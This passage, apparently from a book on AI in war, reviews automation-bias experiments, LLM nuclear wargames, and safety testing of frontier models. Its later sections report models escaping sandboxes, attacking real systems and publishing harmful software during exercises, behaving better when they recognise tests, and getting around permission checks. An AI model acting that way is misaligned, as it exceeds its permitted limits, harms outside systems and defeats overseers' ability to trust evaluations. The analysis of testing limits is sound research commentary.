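In an experiment, researchers can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, because they decide when the machine will be wrong and can count how many people notice. Nobody can work out this rate from real incidents, such as the boarding of the Chinese ship, which officials stopped, or the strike on the school in Minab, which nobody stopped, because the mistakes that went unnoticed can't be counted.

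### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, finding out each time whether they were right.
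2. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden.
3. After most answers, they got advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey told them that this teammate had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it.
4. They could then keep their first answer or change it.

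The advice was right or wrong at random, however the survey described the teammate. People changed their answers 23% of the time after getting advice. This understates how often they deferred, because random advice agrees with someone's first answer about half the time. When the advice contradicted them, they probably deferred nearly half the time.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how this varied with a person's background in AI, which they scored by knowledge, familiarity and experience of using it. When the advice came from an AI, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They think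 novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed rely on it about as much as they should.

That may be right, but the curve doesn't establish it. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right, so how often people changed their answers doesn't show how well they used it. They needed to follow the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, and the curve doesn't separate the two. The claim about the best informed has some better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the strongest background in AI used its advice accurately almost 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for those with the weakest. But few participants were experts, with only 25 getting full marks on both questions about AI.

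Participants also did little better than chance, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to follow an adviser that has been extensively tested and trained. The participants' only evidence about the machine was a favourable or unfavourable description, so it is hard to say that they trusted it too much.

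### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original experiment who were also about 18 to 25 and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

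When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. These percentages are of all rounds with wrong advice, including those in which the person's first answer was already wrong. If first answers were right as often as they were during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), wrong advice led cadets to abandon a correct answer about one time in ten, and civilians about one time in three.

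This is encouraging for armies, which can choose and train the people who check their machines. But training may not explain the difference. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, and the five practice rounds used to adjust for skill measure it only roughly. They also took part three years after the civilians, when people had more experience of AI. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove what made the cadets more careful. The cadets also weren't tired, frightened or under orders to approve large numbers of targets quickly, as soldiers in war may be.

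Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. The cadets' response would make sense if the description were true, but it didn't help them in the experiment because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. A badly designed test could mislead careful officers in the same way, and the test that put Lavender's accuracy at 90% may have been badly designed.

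Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI, because a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer seems to count as having rejected the advice. The 516 trials they count for cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets got AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), and in roughly half of those rounds the advice would have matched the cadet's first answer.

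Their historical example of algorithm aversion is also doubtful. They write that Aegis correctly identified Iran Air 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected that identification. But Aegis couldn't tell an airliner from a fighter. The crew ignored its correct measurement of the plane's altitude.

### How many errors a checker lets through

The value of a checker depends on the share of errors they catch and the share of sound proposals they veto. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and is wrong about 100 of them.

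| Checker | Errors caught | Sound targets vetoed | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Catches 80% of errors, vetoes 5% of sound targets | 80 | 45 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Catches 10% of errors, vetoes 5% of sound targets | 10 | 45 | 90 | 9.5% |

The checker who catches 80% of the errors prevents most of the harm but also vetoes 45 sound targets. The one who catches 10% is nearly useless, because vetoing 5% of the list at random would catch five errors, and this checker catches only five more.

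An army could easily fail to notice the difference. The weaker checker vetoes 55 targets, which looks like evidence of independent thought, and a log of approvals and vetoes doesn't show which vetoes were right. The army could test the checker by slipping proposals known to be wrong into the list and counting how many the checker stops. Airports test their staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to luggage scans.

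A more accurate system doesn't make the checker's job easier, because a larger share of the vetoes will be mistaken. Suppose the system is wrong about only ten targets in 1,000, and the checker still catches 80% of errors and wrongly vetoes 5% of sound targets. The checker will then stop eight errors and veto about 50 sound targets, or roughly six for every error stopped. Commanders who notice this may start to ignore the checker. They would be right to do so if an error only wasted a missile, but not if it led to a strike on a school.

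People may also check a machine less carefully when it is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an army replaces a system that makes 100 errors with one that makes 25, and its checkers relax so much that they catch 20% of errors instead of 80%. Either way, 20 wrong targets get through, so civilians are no safer, though the army still benefits by losing fewer sound targets.

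### When the checker reads the same records

In the table, the careful checker catches 80% of errors whatever their cause, but in practice the rate depends heavily on the cause. Suppose 40 of the 100 wrong targets come from software misreading good data, for example by mistaking a tractor for a tank. The checker looks at the picture and catches 80% of these, or 32. The other 60 come from false records, such as a database that lists a school as a barracks. If the checker looks up the building in the same database, they will see the same false record, so they might catch only 5% of these errors, or three. The checker then catches 35 of the 100 errors instead of 80.

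A second checker who works in the same way would reduce the number of wrong targets from 65 to about 56. If each checker had an independent 80% chance of catching each error, only four wrong targets would remain. Recent photographs that exposed half of the remaining false records would help much more than adding a similar checker, leaving fewer than 40 wrong targets.

According to Keating, Palantir responded to the Minab strike with upgrades meant to make Maven recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This could catch a record that is plainly out of date, but it won't catch a false record that looks current unless the review uses evidence from another source.

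In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left these rounds out when they measured automation bias, since nobody can be blamed for missing an error they couldn't have seen. The cadets' good results therefore come from the easier rounds, where they could check the advice. But an officer who sees only what the targeting system displays often can't verify its advice.

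The same arithmetic would apply to an AI that checked people's work, or another AI's. Software could examine the thousandth target as closely as the first, but if it relied on the same records as whoever made the list, it would repeat any errors in them. The aircraft experiments didn't test an AI as the checker. Because the "AI" in them was in effect a coin toss, they also can't show how a person working with a good AI compares with that AI alone.

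### Language models against experts and students

Armies may also want AI to recommend what to do in a crisis. Researchers have studied this by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play wargames.

An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models are long out of date, and because no people played the same game, the results don't show whether people would have done better.

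*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts. Jacquelyn Schneider, the former Air Force intelligence officer, worked on both studies. The experts and the models played the same game, a crisis between the United States and China with two moves, 21 possible actions and no nuclear options. The models agreed with the experts on about half of the actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended partly on the model, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

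The researchers sometimes asked a model to state directly what a team of players would do, and sometimes had it write out the team's discussion first. This choice also changed the number of actions and how aggressive those actions were. Human teams may also decide differently after a discussion, but the simulated players barely responded to one another. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences, which is a serious weakness if an army wants to use them to predict how a particular enemy will behave.

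*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of university students in four simulated crises, including ones over Taiwan and Greenland. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students' choice between 17% and 33% of the time.

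This means that nobody should use these models as a substitute for the students after the first round. It doesn't mean that the models played badly or at random, because a single group of students made each choice, and another group might have disagreed with that group just as often. The models' explanations were mostly about stability and cooperation, even though their actions became more severe in the second round, so anyone who judged the models by their explanations would have expected gentler actions.

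### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

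At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic attacks on targets such as cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, in a scenario where it expected an imminent first strike by its opponent. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 made extreme choices that the game then escalated to all-out war. To imitate the confusion of war, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear move with one up to three steps higher. This may also have caused some of the tactical strikes, since a tactical strike is three steps above moving nuclear weapons forward.

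None of the eight options for making concessions was ever used. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The models explained their moves in the language of Cold War strategy. Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Gemini treated its reputation for being unpredictable as an asset and threatened to attack cities. GPT-5.2 usually tried to limit the damage. In one game it held back for 18 turns while it lost ground. Then, close to the deadline, it chose several tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned these strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and population.

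GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one test may be dangerous when time is short. That's a reasonable warning, but the scenarios with deadlines also described greater dangers, such as the overthrow of the government, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to the deadline.

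### What Payne's game rewarded

Payne says that his models used nuclear weapons at a remarkably high rate by historical standards. But real leaders faced different conditions from the players in his game. On each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was bigger. A side that gained enough territory won. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but killing civilians carried no penalty in itself. The rules treated nuclear use as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn.

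One rule even rewarded being the first to use a nuclear weapon. The game gave each action a score, with 350 for threatening the enemy's forces and 850 for threatening its cities. But the threat to cities counted as only 350 until somebody had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne wanted to represent the idea that threats aren't fully believable until then. The models couldn't see these scores, but after every turn they could see who had gained ground.

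The rules also help to explain why nobody made concessions, a result that Payne finds "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". A player who made a concession lost territory to an opponent who didn't, and got no credit for any lives the concession might have saved. One side's gain was always the other's loss, whereas leaders in a real crisis can trade concessions and both be better off.

Some of the instructions also came close to asking for a nuclear strike. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the instructions included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and stated that success required decisive nuclear action. The best evidence that the rules don't explain everything is that the three models behaved differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

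Payne also gave the two leaders personalities much like Kennedy's and Khrushchev's. One was young, charismatic and educated at Harvard, and the other was an erratic party boss of humble origins. The second leader's briefing described his style as "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini later wrote that it was using its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool. Such passages may reflect how well a model plays a part more than what it would recommend to a general. Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive style whichever leader it played, which is some evidence that the briefings didn't fully determine the models' behavior.

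Models' training data could also matter. Payne notes that it includes Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Fiction may have a similar influence, since thrillers usually depend on escalating conflict. If so, the same model might respond differently to a scenario that looked less like a story.

### The same model in different games

Two later experiments allow a rough test of this because they also used GPT-5.2. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which two nations compete for an invented resource. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and the instructions didn't mention civilians.

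*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was closer to a staff exercise. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models chose from a fixed list of options, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

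| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Last move of a board game, with no possible retaliation | 100% of answers in English |
| Payne, with a deadline | Long crisis between two nuclear powers | 8 of 8 games |
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis between two nuclear powers | 1 of 6 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in a scenario written by experts | Under 2% of answers |

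These rates measure different things. A long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon, and a model with a 2% chance of using one on each turn would use at least one in about a third of 20-turn games (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). But game length can't explain why GPT-5.2 always launched in Touchent's game, where it made only one decision. The simplest explanation is that it was told to win a board game and did. People also bomb each other's cities in strategy games, and this isn't treated as evidence of what they would do as president.

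So whether GPT-5.2 is willing to use nuclear weapons depends on the situation. This makes the headlines less alarming, but it gives an army little reassurance. A commander would want to know which of these situations a real crisis would resemble, and a real crisis might well involve a deadline, a threat to the government and a leader who expected to win.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

It is more worrying when a model's recommendations change while the situation stays the same than when they change with the situation. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning the board game, it launched 40% of the time if the instructions were in English and never if they were in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when also told to reason in English and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese.

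Japanese had a similar effect on some others, but five of the nine models launched in most cases whatever the language. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more weight to the victims, which is plausible but hard to test without seeing the models' training data. The effect of ordering Claude to reason in English is almost as troubling. An officer might add such an instruction to make the analysis easier to check, without knowing that it could change the recommendation.

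Models can also give different answers to the same scenario. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers matched for only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows a good deal of randomness, and a less random setting might produce more matching answers. But that would partly hide the uncertainty, because the model would repeat one of several possible answers more often without a better basis for choosing it.

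This is the same kind of inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found in everyday tasks, and it supports the claim that nobody can predict AI well enough to let it decide. But consistency isn't enough to justify letting AI decide. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers about escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of cases. Users can detect an inconsistent model by asking it the same question several times, but this won't reveal a model that is consistently wrong.

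Jensen and colleagues found that nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model, and were far more common than nuclear use. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of cases when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in how countries plan to use their weapons rather than prejudice. The questions have no right answers to check against, and a list of five options leaves out much of what a diplomat would suggest. When the researchers added "None of the above" to some of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions to them.

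### Players aren't leaders either

The wargames would be more useful with a good human standard for comparison. No people played Payne's game, and Jensen and colleagues didn't put their questions to any experts. If 20 generals answered the same question five times over several months, they might not be very consistent either.

Even if models matched human players perfectly, they might not match real leaders, because the players know that nobody will die. A student who orders a blockade of Taiwan in a game doesn't have to face voters, bury soldiers or live with the decision, and neither does an expert. An expert may also take risks to make the exercise interesting, or act more cautiously than usual because colleagues are watching. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts playing a game, and the difference between models and a real president might be larger or smaller than the one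 they measured.

The record of real leaders isn't a good standard either. The models in Payne's game look reckless compared with leaders since 1945, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon. But Payne points out that nuclear powers have had few severe crises with each other, and that the record has the same bias as the famous false alarms, since all of these crises ended without nuclear use.

Language models can become less willing to start a war when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war to change another government's policy. He varied the chance of success, public support, military and civilian deaths, and economic cost. The average answer was 21. When he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment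 with human values, the average fell to 7, and every model became less willing. This gives a reason to doubt one argument that games might be better evidence about models than about people, which is that a person knows whether a war is real, while a model receives text either way and so should be less likely to behave differently in a game.

The sentence also changed which factors most affected the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because success and public support affected the answers less; the effect of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin warns against treating the low scores as evidence that the models are safe for military use. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, its behaviour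 in a wargame may not reliably predict its advice in a war.

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A model is more likely to recommend something and leave the decision to a person, so the two kinds of experiment need to be combined. Researchers could have officers manage a crisis with or without a model's advice, including cases where the advice is rash and cases where the officer's own first plan is rash. They could then count how often the advice persuaded officers to make a dangerous move and how often it dissuaded them from one. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of whether models change people's decisions in more realistic settings. Such a study should also vary whether officers have evidence that the model hasn't already summarised for them.

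## What safety tests can show about the newest AI models

Companies test frontier models heavily before releasing them, but the tests don't show how a model will behave in conditions unlike the tests. This is a better argument against letting AI decide in war than the claim that nobody knows how AI behaves, which is an exaggeration. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic has published a lot about the model and about its predecessors' failures. Only organisations Anthropic has approved get direct access to it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the version for everyone else, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

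### The results for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic looked in particular for misalignment, which is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users want. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes the tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. They covered cheating during training, impossible tasks, honesty, and escapes from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain the model. In one test, Anthropic weakened the sandbox and measured how often the model used login credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

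The fall from 39% is almost certainly too big to be due to chance. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is so small that Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 scenarios for each model to be confident it was real.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases such ratings on three claims. The expected harm from known misalignment is low, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from whatever remains. The rating therefore depends partly on Anthropic's monitoring, which an army running the model on a classified network might not have. It also concerns catastrophes, which probably wouldn't include a strike on the wrong house. Anthropic doesn't treat the rating as clearance for weapons, since it says frontier models aren't reliable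 enough for fully autonomous weapons.

The "low" rating also depends on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the model before Mythos 5.2, raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low", although Mythos 5.1 had behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's main audit. It did so because recent incidents had made Anthropic less certain of its own assessments. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, but calls ratings like this "a function of vibes". Some outside testing had a different purpose, such as the independent evaluator METR's (2026) test of Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before its release. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that test.

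### What the tests of Mythos 5 missed

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the older Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises' instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

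The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test of the model's hacking skills. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI also had this problem in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

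Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. It then built new tests that imitated parts of the incidents. One was a hacking exercise that the model couldn't complete within the rules. Another was an ordinary programming task that it couldn't finish without probing the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
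|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Even so, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about twice as often as Opus 4.8, which it had supposedly resembled. The earlier tests may have been accurate for what they covered, but none combined an impossible exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real.

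Sonnet 5 looks safer than Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise but more dangerous in the sandbox. The 0% for Mythos 5.1 is not fully reassuring, because an outside tester had already seen the model read files outside its sandbox, in an incident that Anthropic rated as minor. No single number can measure how safe a model is, and an army would have to test it on the army's own tasks.

Commanders in war often give orders that nobody can carry out within the rules. A commander may tell a system to destroy a rocket launcher by dawn but forbid strikes near the village where the launcher is parked. Soldiers sometimes break the rules in that position too, but armies have long known this. Anthropic released Mythos 5 before it learned how the model responds to such tasks.

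### When a model recognises a test

Mythos 5.2's good results are harder to interpret because the model often recognises tests. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge how often suspecting a test affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic warned that the model's frequent suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

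cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this suspicion changes what Mythos 5.2 does. Evidence from other models points in both directions. Chupilkin found that models became less willing to start a war when he told them that he was testing their alignment. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's work on an earlier model, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test. The model then cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, though the change had little effect on deception. Both results suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, especially when the user has bad intentions.

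But in Anthropic's hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only after writing that some part of the situation was fake. They were right about that, so the test may have made them look more dangerous than they are. In the original incident, though, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Armies hold exercises that are meant to look like war, so a model in a real war would have some reason to conclude that it was in an exercise.

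Nobody knows how much this affects the comparison between old and new models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. An army should see the same improvement in the field if it came from training, but may see none if the models recognised the tests.

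### How many clean trials it takes

Even if a system passes every trial and the trials were fair, it could still have a failure rate too low to have shown up yet. If it fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value that would make this chance only 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*.

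After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That could still mean up to ten failures on average if the system picks 1,000 targets, the number Maven helped the US military pick for the first day of the war with Iran. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number needed to about 47,000. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because at that rate about four friendly aircraft looked like missiles in the example based on the Patriot batteries in Iraq.

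An army could never test-fire 30,000 real missiles, but it can easily run software 30,000 times. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. Making trials independent and similar to the situation the army cares about is much harder than running many of them.

Anthropic tested for biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, by running each model five times through each of 12 scenarios. If a model had passed all 60 runs, and the runs were independent, its failure rate would probably be below 5%. But the runs may not be independent, because a model that handles a scenario well once may handle it well every time. In that case the test amounts to only 12 trials, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 22%.

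A model's ability to recognise tests reduces the number of useful trials in a similar way. Suppose a model recognises 95% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Out of 30,000 trials without a failure, only 1,500 are evidence of how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real, so the upper limit on its failure rate in such situations rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The tester would need 600,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000.

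A model that rarely misbehaves can still be risky. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety controls and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it examined. In a million responses, that could be nearly a hundred cases, plus any that the monitoring missed. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, quotes the company calling the model both its best-aligned so far and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

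### Why war breaks the assumptions

The four incidents involved seven runs, a tiny share of the 481 million transcripts. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 went too far in 9 of 43 runs. The figures cover different models and count somewhat different things. But failure rates also depend on the conditions, and much of the gap presumably exists because very few of the 481 million transcripts involved both a hacking task and a connection to the real internet.

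This matters in war because conditions change. Suppose a targeting model fails once in 100,000 cases of the kind its testers tried, but once in 20 when smoke hides half the picture, a condition they didn't test. If smoke affects only 2% of cases in the next war, the overall failure rate will be about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the rate in the tests. More trials in clear weather would not have revealed this.

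An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for weaknesses. Random trials measure how often a system fails on average, but an enemy who finds a one-in-a-million failure will recreate its conditions as often as possible. Dummy tanks have fooled many human soldiers too, but soldiers start looking more carefully once they hear about the trick. A model may keep making the same mistake until someone notices and corrects it, although the correction can then reach every copy in a day.

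Copies of the same model are also likely to fail together. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. If the failures are independent, there will be an average of one wrong attack per mission, and ten or more will happen in about one mission in nine million. If every drone runs the same model and sees the same misleading sign, all 1,000 might attack the wrong vehicle in one mission and none in the other 999. Both cases average one wrong attack per mission, so they would look the same in a test that reported only the average.

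People can also fail in the same way as one another. The Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the same software. But soldiers differ in eyesight, temperament and experience, and on the morning that the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the captain of the USS *Sides* correctly judged that it was not a threat. If the same model had been making the decision on both ships, a second opinion would have been much less useful.

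### Advice that looks wrong to an expert

Commanders could worry less about test results if they could follow the reasoning behind a model's advice. The models' opacity makes this difficult, and *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) argues that it will be hardest when the advice is most valuable. Hill is the War College professor who wrote about human intuition with Gerras, and Blair is a US Army officer.

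They argue that an AI worth consulting will sometimes find a plan that no commander would have thought of. The more original the plan, the less a commander's experience helps in judging it. The AI can explain the plan, but the explanation may sound plausible and have little to do with how the AI reached its answer, and in war nobody will have time to check. So the commander must either act on advice they don't understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who accepts such advice.

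Hill and Blair compare this to the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which General Ulysses Grant cut his army off from its supplies and marched into enemy territory. General William Sherman, an excellent soldier, thought the plan reckless, but it worked. They also mention the program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go with the help of a move that experts first took for a mistake.

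People remember both examples because the strange plan succeeded. A terrible plan would also have looked wrong to Sherman, and most plans that look terrible to an expert probably are. AlphaGo had also played an enormous number of games against itself, under fixed rules that determined who won. An army can't fight the next war repeatedly to find out whether its AI's strange plans are good.

A later case supports their warning about explanations. In July 2026, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real systems because they believed, as they had said, that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic built the models and could examine their internal activity, but still got this wrong at first, and an officer in the middle of a battle would be less likely to get it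 right.

Hill and Blair propose having several independently built AIs work on the same problem instead of relying on explanations. If the AIs agreed, the commander could trust the result, and if they disagreed, people would investigate. The proposal is modeled on artillery practice, where two teams calculate how to aim a gun and fire only if their answers match.

The proposal works well against errors that the AIs don't share. But AIs that read the same false records will tend to make the same mistake, as will human checkers who all consult the same database. Three AIs that relied on the old label for the school in Minab might all have recommended the school as a target.

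The proposal also suits its problem badly. If only one of the AIs finds the brilliant plan, the others will disagree with it, and the plan will go to a commander who, by Hill and Blair's argument, can't judge it. In Payne's crisis simulations, three leading models played the same game in very different ways, which weakens the possible reply that good enough AIs will all find the plan. Strong chess programs do often choose the same surprising move, but perhaps only because winning is clearly defined in chess.

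### Track records

People are opaque too, since nobody can inspect how a general's brain works, and generals also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Sherman could trust Grant's plan for Vicksburg without understanding it because he knew Grant and had fought under him at Shiloh the year before. Hill and Blair conclude that commanders should trust AI in the same way, based on its results.

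Comparing a model's record with a general's is reasonable, and in some respects the comparison favours the model. A general's record is short and depends heavily on luck. If 1,000 officers each fought five battles with an even chance of winning each one, about 31 would win all five by luck alone. A model can have a record of millions of decisions, and researchers can rerun any of them. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an experimental model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real. Anthropic then reran the model from earlier points in the same episode and found that it usually carried on, so the original run alone would have made its judgement look better than it was. Researchers cannot rerun Petrov's decision to find out how often he would have reported the missiles.

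But Sherman could rely on his experience of Grant partly because Grant was the same man in 1863 as in 1862. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after releasing it in September 2026, so an army that spent a year getting to know a model would know one several versions out of date. The Risk Report uses experience with earlier models as one reason to expect good behaviour from later ones, but says that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Something like this seems to have happened with Mythos 5, which behaved much worse than Opus 4.8 in the hacking exercise.

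An army could avoid this by keeping one model for years, as it does with rifles. The model would then have a track record worth trusting, but it would be weaker than the enemy's.

Sherman could also draw on what he knew about people in general. Everyone has been tired, frightened or too proud to admit a mistake, and can guess how that would affect a colleague. An officer who plans well in one campaign will probably plan sensibly in the next. Models' abilities don't go together in the ways people's do, and it would have been hard to guess from Mythos 5's other work that it would publish harmful software to finish an exercise. Grant had also earned his reputation in real battles, against enemies who were trying to beat him, while a model's record consists mostly of tests and office work.

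### What would weaken the claim of ignorance

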